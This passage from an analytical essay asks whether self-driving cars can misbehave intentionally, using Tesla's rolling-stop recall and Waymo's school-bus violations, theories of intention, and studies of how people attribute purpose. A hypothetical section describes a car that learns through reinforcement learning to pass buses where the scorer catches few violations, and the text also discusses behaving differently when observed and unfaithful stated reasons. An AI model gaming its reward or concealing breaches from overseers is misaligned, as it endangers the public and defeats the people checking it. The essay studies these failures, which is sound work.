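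The standard lists other ways a system without faults can become dangerous. The software may handle variations in sensor input badly, or its decisions may not match what people expect of it. The standard also covers advice from remote staff if it can lead to a hazard. The engineers' practice thus agrees with de Haas and Houkes in not treating the software as the whole system.

The boundary between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO (2022) concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, and separates them mainly because they need different measures. That is a good practical reason, because engineers can find a fault by checking a system against its specification, but this check won't reveal a gap in the specification itself. To find gaps, they have to look for situations nobody has thought of, and ISO 21448 devotes a clause to evaluating "unknown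 scenarios".

Whether a car malfunctioned depends largely on what its software is compared with. Floridi and colleagues compare a program with its own design, which every copy matches. An engineer who compares it with its specification will find some faults, and one who compares it with what the road requires will find many more failures. The last comparison is the one that matters to other drivers. It is fair to call the pickup collisions malfunctions in this broad sense, as long as the word isn't taken to mean that something broke.

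### What counts as a defect in law

American recall law does not rely on these distinctions. NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The statute specifies only that "defect" includes any defect in performance, construction, a component or material, so the courts have had to define the term more fully.

NHTSA (2016) set out its reading of the case law on defects in a nonbinding bulletin on automated driving. Under that reading, a defect can lie in the design, and software counts as vehicle equipment. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that NHTSA could find a defect without identifying any engineering failure, as long as the part had failed a significant number of times in normal operation. A significant number meant more than a trivial one, but not necessarily a large share of the total. If the root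 cause is known, a defect can exist before anything has failed on the road.

To assess future risk, NHTSA considers how likely the hazard is, how often it might occur and how severe it would be. In a case about carburettors that could cause engine fires, the court thought that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries would be unreasonable. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable mistakes by users, though they don't have to build vehicles that never fail. One of the bulletin's examples is an electronic gear selector that gives so little feedback that a driver might get out wrongly believing the car is in park.

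This helps explain how Waymo could recall thousands of cars without stating a cause. It also makes a recall weak evidence of a malfunction in any narrower sense, because the notice shows only that the manufacturer has accepted that its cars pose an unreasonable risk. The software may have had a bug, met a situation it couldn't handle, or done exactly what its makers wanted.

### When somebody meant it

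Tesla's "rolling stop" feature is a clear example of software doing what its makers wanted. It let cars pass through junctions with stop signs on every road without coming to a complete stop. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that had the beta version of its Full Self-Driving software, which was a driver-assistance system despite its name.

Waymo's notices left the cause of the defect blank, but Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) described a feature that "is designed to" let the car go through an all-way stop without stopping completely if seven conditions were met. The driver had to have enabled the feature in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, with enough visibility, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving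 cars near the junction. If any condition was not met, the car would stop completely.

The behavior was intentional, and the feature had been on the road since October 2020. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended it after the recall in a post that Claims Journal (2022) quoted, saying that the car merely slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear. According to the filing, the feature allowed almost three times that speed. NHTSA replied that the law forbids selling vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe", as CBS News' *Tesla Recall* also reported.

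Templeton, who had criticised Waymo over the Chandler ride, thought the regulator had gone too far. His 4brad blog post *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* called the recall a surprisingly bold use of power and probably a terrible idea, however bad Tesla was. Tesla's filing describes the decision as voluntary, but it also shows that Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January and made the decision on 20 January, which is some reason to doubt that description.

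NHTSA's position seems stronger, though there is a case for Templeton's. Human drivers often roll through empty junctions, many of them with less care than the seven conditions demanded, and Tesla knew of no crash or injury that the feature had caused. But the conditions required only that the software detect no pedestrians, and it could miss one. A full stop gives a car that has missed a child a few more seconds to detect the child. Those seconds were worth keeping in experimental software that relied on the driver to catch its mistakes.

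People, not the car, intended this rule-breaking. Tesla's engineers wrote the feature, the company released it, and drivers turned it on. Senator Blumenthal's office (2022) published a letter to Tesla objecting to "design choices" that seemed to encourage unsafe driving. The letter describes three driving profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. In the Assertive profile, a car would follow other cars more closely and might roll through stop signs. If such a car seemed aggressive because it failed to stop, it would have been behaving as the selected profile allowed.

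Waymo made a related change later. Katherine Bindley, a technology reporter at the Wall Street Journal, wrote about Waymo cars that had begun to drive more boldly. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a December interview about her reporting, describes abrupt lane changes, illegal U-turns and risky manoeuvres. It attributes them to a programming change that, according to the company, was meant to make the cars "confidently assertive".

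The evidence of intent is thinner here than in Tesla's case. Waymo wanted its cars to be assertive, but that doesn't mean anyone there wanted illegal U-turns. If the planning software works by adding up penalties, lowering the penalty for a bold manoeuvre will make the car merge more readily and may also make it turn where it shouldn't. The U-turns would then be a side effect that the engineers could have foreseen and avoided, so Floridi and colleagues could call them a misfunction. They could not call Tesla's rolling stop a misfunction, because it was not a side effect.

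ISO 21448 defines a specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour as insufficient, whether someone overlooked the danger or accepted it as a design choice. This is reasonable for an engineer, since the remedy in both cases is to change the specification. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether there was misbehaviour and whose it was.

### Sorting the cases

The table gives each case the category that fits it best on the public evidence. Several could move if the companies disclosed more.

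| Case | Category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo hits a utility pole in a Phoenix alley, 2024 | Fault | The map fell short of Waymo's own specification. The low damage score, taken alone, looks more like an insufficiency. |
| Two Waymos hit the same towed pickup, 2023 | Insufficiency | No part broke, and the software mispredicted a rare kind of movement. |
| Emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead (ISO's example) | Insufficiency | The system works as its makers intended but cannot reliably tell the two apart. |
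| Waymo slows for a flooded lane but drives on, 2026 | Insufficiency | The response was too weak for the hazard. If engineers ruled out stopping on fast roads, it was a design choice. |
| Waymos block junctions in the San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Insufficiency | Waymo chose to have cars ask staff for confirmation, but the arrangement could not handle so many requests at once. |
| Teslas roll through stop signs, 2020 to 2022 | Design choice | Engineers wrote the feature and set its conditions. |
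| Waymos drive more assertively, 2025 | Design choice | Waymo wanted bolder driving. The illegal U-turns may have been an unintended result. |

Sorting cases this way requires a written account of what the car should do, but newer systems learn much of this from examples. Engineers train a pedestrian detector on labelled images and test it until the results are good enough, without writing a definition of a pedestrian. If the detector then misses a person carrying a mattress, one cannot say whether the software departed from its specification or the specification had a gap, because no line of it describes people with mattresses. ISO 21448 covers the insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence, which is a sensible place to put them, but it settles the question partly by default.

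Design choices are also harder to identify when a system learns to drive from recordings of human drivers. If many of those drivers roll through stop signs, the system may do the same, even though no engineer wrote a 5.6 mph limit into its code. The company could not list the conditions for this behavior in a recall notice, because it would not know them. It also could not simply switch the behavior off, and would have to retrain the system or add a rule on top.

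Whether anybody chose this behaviour would depend on what the company knew. If its engineers saw the car rolling through stop signs in testing and released the software anyway, their decision would be very close to Tesla's. If nobody noticed, it would be an unknown insufficiency. ISO's definitions cover both known and unknown insufficiencies, so the same behaviour in the same software could become a design choice once an engineer learned of it and decided not to fix it.

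Evidence of whether engineers meant the cars not to stop would be in the company's internal records, whose contents seldom appear in recall notices. NHTSA could act without that evidence because its test for a defect can rest on performance alone. Investigators could count how often the cars fail to stop and assess how dangerous that is before establishing intent.

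## Could a self-driving car misbehave on purpose?

Tesla's engineers deliberately designed their cars to roll through stop signs, so people made the decision to break that rule. A car would need intentions of its own to break a rule on purpose. Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 is a good test of this idea, because the cars had detected the bus and had usually stopped, or begun to stop, before they drove on. Waymo told the regulator that the software had "reasoned that it should proceed".

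### A courtesy to the bus

All fifty American states forbid drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped to load or unload children. Drivers must wait until the bus turns off its red lights and folds in its stop arm. NHTSA attributed 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to drivers who illegally passed stopped school buses, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), and almost half of the dead were pedestrians under 18.

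Waymo's software also tries to keep its cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's notice, which NHTSA published as recall 25E084, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the way. Earlier releases also tried to keep clear of priority vehicles, but Waymo said this problem appeared only with the August release.

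The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the stop arm had retracted. The company's monitoring caught it. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta made a more complicated maneuver, which may or may not be the same event. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus, and turned left again to drive down the other side. During the maneuver, it passed close to children getting off.

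NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while looking into why their cars were passing school buses more often, and on 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The fix, which reached the cars between 5 and 17 November, stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for the school bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, for 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of no collisions and of 12 citations, the last on 14 November.

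The violations continued, and Austin's school district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked. It covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents in its earlier investigation came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents that is. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is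 some evidence of progress, though a citation requires somebody to catch the car, and schools were on holiday for part of that time.

### Goal, rule and choice

These failures were probably not intentional. The argument is that misbehaving on purpose requires a goal, an understanding of the rule that stands in the way, and a choice to break that rule. A teenager who swerves round a school bus because he is late meets all three conditions. Waymo's software has something like a goal, but on this argument it does not understand the rule and so cannot choose to break it. Each step of the argument needs checking, and some are weaker than others.

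The software does have goals of a sort, as it did in Chandler, and the three turns in Atlanta are hard to describe without saying that the car was trying to get past. People supplied those goals, including the assertive driving that Waymo wanted from its cars in 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian who noticed a Waymo accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front and correctly guessed that someone had changed the programming. But goals supplied by someone else are still goals, as they are for any employee, so their origin does little to settle whether a car could misbehave on purpose.

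It is harder to tell whether the software had the school bus rule. Judging by its behaviour, it had a fair amount of the rule, since it stopped. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin sent remote staff a question about whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The law depends on that condition, so something in the system must represent it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against traffic laws and physical limits. It is not public whether that layer included the school bus rule in the autumn of 2025, but if it did, it did not stop the cars from passing the buses.

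The software seems to have lacked an understanding of the rule's purpose. Someone who knows that the arm is out because children may be crossing would not take it as a signal to clear the road. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's school district, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. A car that stops and then goes is following a rule, but the wrong one. Many human drivers do worse, and the district's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But a human driver who is told why the rule exists can work out what to do when a minibus with no lights is dropping off children. Waymo's engineers corrected the software by changing a ranking, and nothing suggests that it could have used such an explanation.

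That leaves choice. The software did select one option over others. People often argue that it cannot choose because it only executes its instructions, but the same reasoning would rule out human choice, since neurons follow the laws of physics. The software misbehaved on purpose only if it represented driving on as a breach of the rule and drove on anyway.

Waymo's description of the fix comes uncomfortably close to this. The new software does not "prioritize" moving over staying stationary, which implies that the old software weighed both options and favored moving, like a driver who knows she should wait but goes anyway. But a defiant driver goes because she wants something more than she wants to comply. On Waymo's account, the software went because a false prediction made going seem considerate. The choice step still holds, but it depends on what the software represented at that moment,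 and the only public evidence about that is a few paragraphs written by Waymo.

### Treating the car as a believer

The most permissive account of intention comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can work from its physics, from what its designers built it to do, or from what he called the intentional stance. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, quotes Dennett's method for the third, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. The beliefs are tools for prediction, and nothing inside the thing has to look like one, so the stance works on a robot vacuum cleaner that "wants" to recharge.

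Dennett's approach also works for the cars in the school bus cases. If the car believes that the bus is trying to get going and wants to keep out of its way, you would expect it to stop, wait a moment and move off, perhaps steering round the bus. For a bystander, this predicts the car's behaviour better than any available mechanical description, since nobody can predict a car's next move from the parameters of its neural networks. A defender of Dennett could reply to the whole three-part argument that if talk of goals and beliefs predicts the car best, no further fact would make it "really" intentional or not, and that the same is true of people.

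One answer is that a better description did exist, inside Waymo. Engineers who knew about the courtesy feature and the new prediction method could tell which release was to blame and what to change, which a description in terms of beliefs and desires would not have told them. Datteri makes a related point about the intentional stance in general: because Dennett declined to define rationality, the stance often yields no precise prediction. It yields none here, since a rational agent that believes the bus wants to move and that the stop arm is out might wait or go. Predicting which requires knowing how the software ranked the two, and that is a fact about its design.

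The intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Even if we fully accept this approach, the description that best predicts the car's behaviour is of a driver who wrongly thinks he is holding up a school bus and tries to get out of its way. That is a mistake rather than defiance. The idea that the car wants to get past school buses predicts its behaviour less well, because it doesn't explain why the cars stopped at all or why the behaviour began with one release in one month.

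The polite driver explanation does not fit the cars that Hafezizadeh said never stopped at all, and Waymo's explanation does not fit them well either. Those cars may have failed in a more ordinary way, such as not recognising the bus.

### Plans and side effects

Michael Bratman's account of intention requires more than predictable behaviour. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treated an intention as a commitment within a plan. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go. She works out how to get to the airport and turns down a dinner that would clash with the flight.

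A Waymo's trip partly fits this description. The destination stays fixed while the software keeps looking for ways to reach it, as it did in Chandler long after a person would have given up. Passing the school bus fits badly, because there is no sign that the software planned the pass in advance or arranged anything else around it. The car passed the bus once the software computed that the car was in the way.

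Bratman also separated what people intend from what they merely bring about, using the example of two bomber pilots. One drops his bombs to kill children because he thinks the terror will weaken the enemy. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will also kill children in the school next door. If someone had evacuated the school beforehand, the terror bomber would have to find another target, but the strategic bomber could carry on as planned, because the deaths were only a by-product of his plan. Similarly, if the bus had folded in its arm a second before the Waymo moved, the car could still have done what it was trying to do. The breach was a by-product of getting out of the way, and the software probably didn't even foresee it as a breach.

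The comparison suggests a way of testing for intention: vary the scene and see which outcomes the car keeps working towards. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, turned this into a calculation. They treat the car's software as a policy, a function that picks an action in every situation, and compare it with the other policies that a car could reasonably follow. For any event, such as a collision, they compute three probabilities. One is the chance that the car's own policy leads to the event, and the others are the highest and lowest chances that any policy in the comparison would give. The gap between the highest and lowest is the "scope of agency". If it is close to zero, the car could do little either way and its behaviour is no evidence of anything. Otherwise they compute an intention-quotient:

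$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{car}} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

A quotient near 1 means the car did about as much as possible to bring the event about, and a quotient near 0 means it did about as much as possible to avoid it. They average the quotient over a stretch of driving, giving more weight to the moments when the car's choices mattered most. They count an average above an upper threshold as evidence of intention and one below a lower threshold as evidence against it. If the average falls in between, they generate variations on the scene and average over those as well.

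Here is how the calculation might go for the school bus, with invented numbers. The most careful policy still has a 2 per cent chance of passing the bus while its arm is out, perhaps because it misses the arm, and the policy most determined to pass has a 98 per cent chance. The faulty software has a 90 per cent chance in the situation that triggered the fault. The scope of agency is 0.98 minus 0.02, or 0.96, which is large. The quotient is 0.90 minus 0.02, divided by 0.96, or about 0.92. Because this exceeds the upper threshold, set here at 0.75, the procedure stops and reports evidence that the car intended to pass the bus.

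That answer looks wrong, for the reason Bratman's pilots illustrate. In a single scene, getting out of the way and passing the bus are the same movement, so a policy that is very good at one is very good at the other. The two can be distinguished only by changing the scene. An investigator could test three variations with the same bus and the same arm, in which the software does not classify the car as blocking anything. If the car then had only a 5 per cent chance of passing, the quotient would fall to about 0.03. The average over all four scenes would be about 0.25, which is evidence against intention if the lower threshold is 0.3. But the procedure generates variations only when the original scene is inconclusive, and this one was not. An investigator would have to run them anyway and choose them well, since the score would stay high if the software classified the car as in the way in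 every variation.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues use "intention" to mean only the state of the world towards which an agent plans, and the calculation is the most exact proposal available for intention in that sense. It requires the car's actual policy and a realistic model of the street, both of which Waymo has. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can replay "what if" versions of an event, for instance to find out whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. Waymo could use the same tool to test what a car would have done if the stop arm had been retracted or the bus had stood a metre further back, but nobody outside the company can run that experiment.

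### Agency without intention

Some philosophers think looking for intentions is a distraction. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, defines an agent as anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. If an agent can cause moral good or harm, they count it as a moral agent, even if it has no mind. They say it can be accountable for harm, meaning that it caused the harm and people may have to modify it or switch it off, but it isn't responsible in the sense that would make blame appropriate.

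Floridi and Sanders treat agency as relative to a "level of abstraction", so whether a Waymo meets these conditions depends on how closely one looks. On any given day, a single car runs the software release it received and does not change its own rules. The larger system of cars, training and updates does change. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which software flags poor driving, generates better alternatives as training data, and feeds them into the next version. At that level, the system that passed the school buses learns, although people decide when to release what it has learned.

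On this account, the car can reasonably be said to have misbehaved, because its software was the source of a harmful breach and correcting the software was the right response. The account does not support the claim that the car misbehaved on purpose.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm distinguished several grades of agency and applied them to self-driving cars. The simplest agents pursue goals based on representations of their surroundings, and more advanced ones do so within rules. Responsible agents can also understand criticism of their actions and respond by defending them or changing. Nyholm placed self-driving cars below this last grade. They follow rules in a limited domain and defer to the people who supervise them, who can stop them or take over. He concluded that humans and cars collaborate, with humans in charge.

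The incident of 12 January looks almost like an illustration of this. By the NTSB's count, six vehicles passed that bus. Three human drivers passed it after the Waymo had stopped, and a fourth passed before the Waymo received a reply to its question. The Waymo then passed because its supervisor gave it a wrong answer, and another human driver followed. The Waymo was the only one of the six known to have requested guidance first. It broke the law by deferring to its supervisor, which is close to the opposite of going rogue.

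Nyholm's description fits the events of 22 September less well. The cars that moved off by themselves that autumn did so without requesting human guidance, and the supervision came weeks later as a software update. That is still supervision, but it could not have stopped any of those cars from passing a bus.

### What evidence would justify "rogue"?

Continuing a behavior after being corrected, hiding it, or disobeying the operator to pursue some other goal would be evidence that a car had turned against the people running it.

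The school bus case appears to supply the first, because Waymo's cars kept passing buses after the company corrected them. *Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Not Stopping For School Buses*, in The Autopian, quotes an Austin official who said that about 98 per cent of people who receive one violation never receive another, while Waymo's system did not appear to be learning. The comparison is less fair than it sounds because it counts Waymo's entire Austin fleet as one offender, while a person with a ticket is one driver who meets a few buses a week. Violations per bus encountered would be a more useful measure, but that figure is not public.

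Repeated violations also mean something different in software, which, unlike a driver who reoffends after a fine, doesn't know it has been ticketed. Correcting software means replacing part of it, so when the behaviour continues, the most likely explanation is that the engineers did not replace the right part or that there was more than one cause. The record supports this. Austin's lawyers complained of five violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that its updates were in place, but the rollout took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. The January violation came about through a remote worker. In Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Reuters reported that NHTSA will investigate the causes of the later incidents, which nobody has yet established.

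Continued misbehavior after a fix would suggest a purpose if the cars found new ways to reach the same end. For example, once the corrected software no longer drove past a bus to get out of its way, it might stop just short of the distance at which the rule applies and turn down a side street. Or it might pass buses only in places where no fix had taken effect. An agent that wants something tends to find a way around whatever blocks it, whereas a bug doesn't adapt to a fix. No one has reported self-driving cars behaving this way.

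Concealment would be stronger evidence, because a car has little reason to hide a breach unless it represents it as a breach. It would show up as a car behaving differently when it detects signs of observation. In early December Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and the company brought two cars for four hours of tests. Two or three more violations followed. There is no public account of how the cars did in the tests, and a car park without traffic or children differs from a street in many ways besides observation, so the later violations don't show that the cars behaved better because they were being watched. To separate the effect of observation from that of the setting, testers would need to keep the traffic the same and change only the signs that this is a test.

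Volkswagen's diesels cheated on emissions tests by detecting the test and switching to a cleaner mode, but people at Volkswagen had written the software to do that. Finding that a self-driving car had hidden something therefore wouldn't by itself show whether the car or a person was responsible. In the school bus case, Waymo's monitoring found the first event in the cars' own data, and one car referred the crucial question to a human.

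A self-driving car disobeys only if its operator gives a clear instruction that the software receives and could follow, and the software does something else to pursue another goal. A car that fails to understand an instruction is not disobeying it. In September, Waymo's cars had instructions to wait for school buses and not to obstruct them, and the software resolved the conflict badly, as employees might if their manager gave them two rules without saying which came first.

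Waymo's managers come closer than the car does to meeting the three conditions of goal, rule and choice. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a better fix. Waymo declined, and when it announced the recall, it said it believed its updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his newsletter that Waymo was choosing "to gamble with children's lives", as The Verge reported. In another issue, *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he counted at least two failed fixes. The managers knew the law and knew that violations had continued after earlier updates. They did not want their cars to pass school buses, but they accepted some chance that it would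 happen, so they are closer to the strategic bomber than to the terror bomber.

### When the training rewards the wrong thing

A car could more realistically acquire a purpose that nobody gave it through reinforcement learning, which Waymo partly uses to train its driving software. The system tries out behaviour, usually in simulation, and receives rewards or penalties, and training strengthens whatever scores best. If the score does not quite match what the designers wanted, the system can learn behaviour that scores well but that they did not intend.

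The best-known example comes from a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play it. The program learned to circle the boat in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored higher than human players did on average.

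Something similar could happen with a school bus. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in training the car loses 1 point for every second it waits and 200 points for passing a school bus illegally. Waiting through a 40-second stop loses 40 points, so waiting is better if every violation is penalised. But if the scoring software recognises only one illegal pass in ten, the expected penalty is 20 points, and passing scores better than waiting. The same is true whenever the scorer catches fewer than one in five. Training will then push the driving software towards passing, perhaps especially in conditions where the scorer is weakest, such as at dusk or when the bus is half hidden.

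Such a car would look rogue. It would pass buses regularly, and more often when the violation was hard to detect, so it would appear to be hiding what it did. The behaviour would also survive some corrections, because a patch for one kind of bus stop would leave the underlying preference in place. The three conditions would give a less clear answer than they do for the real recall. No engineer would have chosen the goal, but the software would still not need to understand the rule, since it would have learned only that waiting loses points. It would avoid detection without intending to. Calling this "misbehaviour on purpose" would be an exaggeration, but it would be roughly true that the car had a purpose of its own, which was not the case in Chandler.

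No public evidence shows that the school bus failures began this way. Waymo blamed a ranking and a change in prediction. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, told The Verge that the failures looked like the result of a move from separate modules with explicit safety rules towards a single learned model. She was inferring this from outside the company, but the timing is consistent with her view, since the behaviour began with one release that changed a prediction method.

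To guard against bad scoring, Waymo uses a separate program, the Critic, to grade the driving software for safety, legality and smoothness. The company says that without it the driving software would be "grading its own homework". But the two are only partly separate, because the driving software, the simulator that trains it and the Critic all derive from the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model tends to misread the lights on a certain make of bus, the driving software may pass the bus and the Critic may not flag the error. The bus cameras used to cite human drivers share no software with the car, and in Austin they revealed many of Waymo's violations.

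### Cars that give their reasons

Much of the difficulty so far comes from having to infer what the software was computing, but since 2025 some driving models have produced reasons in words. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi describe their newer systems as capable of humanlike reasoning, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, a research model from late 2025, writes a short causal explanation along with the path it plans. Waymo's model has a similar feature. Tsui's conference slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), list "rationales & text tokens" among its outputs.

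Such a text may seem to reveal why the car acted as it did. If a car wrote "the bus is waiting for me to move" and drove past, that would support the polite-driver reading of the school bus recall. If it wrote "the stop arm is out, but waiting will make the trip late", it would seem to have met all three conditions, with a goal, a statement of the rule and a decision to break it.

This works only if the words influenced the driving. In Waymo's design, the part that handles language is too slow to control the car, so it supplies hints about unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire in an otherwise clear road, for example, it might signal that the car should take another route. A different part of the system combines those hints with fast sensor data and generates the path. A sentence about the stop arm could therefore be accurate and have no effect on the steering. The path could also come from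 somewhere else entirely while the sentence gives a plausible explanation for it. People, too, often explain their actions with reasons that occurred to them afterwards.

Nvidia's researchers reported that a round of reinforcement learning improved the consistency of Alpamayo-R1's reasoning with its actions by 37 per cent. That is encouraging, but it also shows that consistency has to be trained. A model rewarded when its explanation matches its path could learn to follow its explanation, or it could learn to write explanations that suit whatever path it was going to take. Either would earn the reward, so an improvement in consistency does not show that the explanation causes the action.

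Only an experiment can show whether the car's written reason influences its path. Researchers can edit the reason without changing the scene and see whether the path changes, or change the scene and see whether the reason and the path change together. For the Atlanta manoeuvre, they could replay the approach with the bus's stop arm folded in, then with the arm out and the words "children are crossing" inserted into the car's reasoning. If the car still drove around the front of the bus, its stated reasons would be very weak evidence of intent, however damning or innocent they sounded.

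## Why do people see intent in the way a car behaves?

Waymo's engineers can replay an incident and check what the software computed. A bystander sees only a car that stops, moves off and stops again, and most people make sense of that by working out what the car is trying to achieve. In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people a film, about two and a half minutes long, of two triangles and a disc moving around. When they asked viewers to write down what had happened, only one described it almost entirely as geometry. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, and interpreted a collision between two shapes as a fight.

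A goal can explain a lot of behaviour in a few words. "The big triangle is chasing the small one" accounts for a long string of movements and predicts the next few. Goals also hold steady when circumstances change. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who intends to drive home and will still get there by another road if the usual one is closed. The same reasoning makes sense of the Chandler van, whose software was still working towards Johnson's destination.

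### Surprise, and a goal that fits

People are more likely to see a mind in something when it behaves unexpectedly. In five studies, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, found that people gave more human qualities to a nonhuman agent when it seemed less predictable. They attributed this to a basic wish to understand and control one's surroundings. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Nicholas Epley, one of the psychologists on the project, gives the example of an ordinary car. If the car starts, you drive off without thinking about it, but if it doesn't, "then you give it a mind" and get angry with it.

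Self-driving cars often surprise people. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), a study of drivers who met automated cars at a motorway on-ramp, one participant complained that a car "didn't know what he wanted to do—accelerate or stop". The participant couldn't tell what the car would do next and described this as the car's indecision.

Surprise doesn't always lead people to suspect a motive. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) reports how sixteen American drivers described the behavior of their partly automated cars. The cars, mostly Teslas, had driver-assistance systems, and the drivers had owned them for at least six months. They freely described the cars in human terms. One driver said his car would try to stop at the top of a hill because it "couldn't see" the road on the other side. Another said that, at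 a complicated junction, the car was "trying to figure out which way to go". Sudden braking for no visible reason, which drivers call phantom braking, baffled them. One driver wondered if the front camera had picked up an optical illusion of a hole in the road, and another suspected the shadows of overpasses.

Nobody in these accounts claimed that the car had braked to frighten them. Braking hard on an empty road serves no purpose that anyone can think of, so the drivers looked for a mistake in what the car had seen. Driving off just as a rescuer walks up, as the Chandler van did, fits a very familiar purpose. This probably explains why people described that ride as an escape, while phantom braking, which is arguably more dangerous, gets called a glitch. Surprise makes people want an explanation, and they settle on intent when they can find a goal that matches the timing. (No experiment has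 tested this account on cars, as far as the published work goes.)

### The same car, with and without a driver

*Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior* (Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke, 2018) makes the most direct comparison between driverless and ordinary cars. Its 49 participants, mostly recruited on the campus of Linköping University in Sweden, saw pictures of a car in eight traffic situations, each with a short written description. In four situations, the car either gave way or failed to give way to a pedestrian or cyclist at a crossing. Two took place in a car park with another car, and two concerned the car's charge level. Each kind of situation had a good and a bad version. For 26 participants, the pictures showed a man at the wheel. The other 23 saw nearly identical pictures with the driver's seat empty.

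Participants rated how intentional the car's behaviour was on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". They then rated seven possible causes, including a conscious goal, a passing state, a lasting disposition and something in the surroundings. The average rating of intent was 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ratings of the causes were also similar in all but three comparisons. Petrovych and colleagues concluded that people see a driverless car's behaviour as goal-directed and judge its causes much as they would for a human driver.

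People rated bad behaviour as more intentional when the car was driverless (an average of 3.71) than when a person was driving (2.97). The effect size, d, was 0.37, or a little over a third of the typical spread in the ratings, which most psychologists would call small to moderate. Uncertainty about how to rate the driverless car explains this gap at least as well as suspicion of driverless cars does. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so even the driverless car's bad behaviour was rated as slightly more unintentional than intentional. The overall averages were nearly equal, which implies that the driverless car scored lower on good behaviour, at about 5.1 against 5.7, though that gap was not statistically significant. The driverless car's ratings for both kinds of behaviour were therefore closer to the midpoint, where people tend to put their answers when they aren't sure.

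The participants also agreed less with one another about the driverless car. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, those who saw a driver reached 0.96 on how intentional the behaviours were, and those who saw an empty seat reached 0.80. Agreement on whether a conscious goal caused the behaviour fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. Agreement on other causes fell much further, from 0.66 to 0.23 on whether the car's own disposition was responsible, and from 0.64 to slightly below zero on whether something in its surroundings was. So people who see the same driverless car judge its aim in much the same way, but agree little or not at all on what else might have caused its behaviour.

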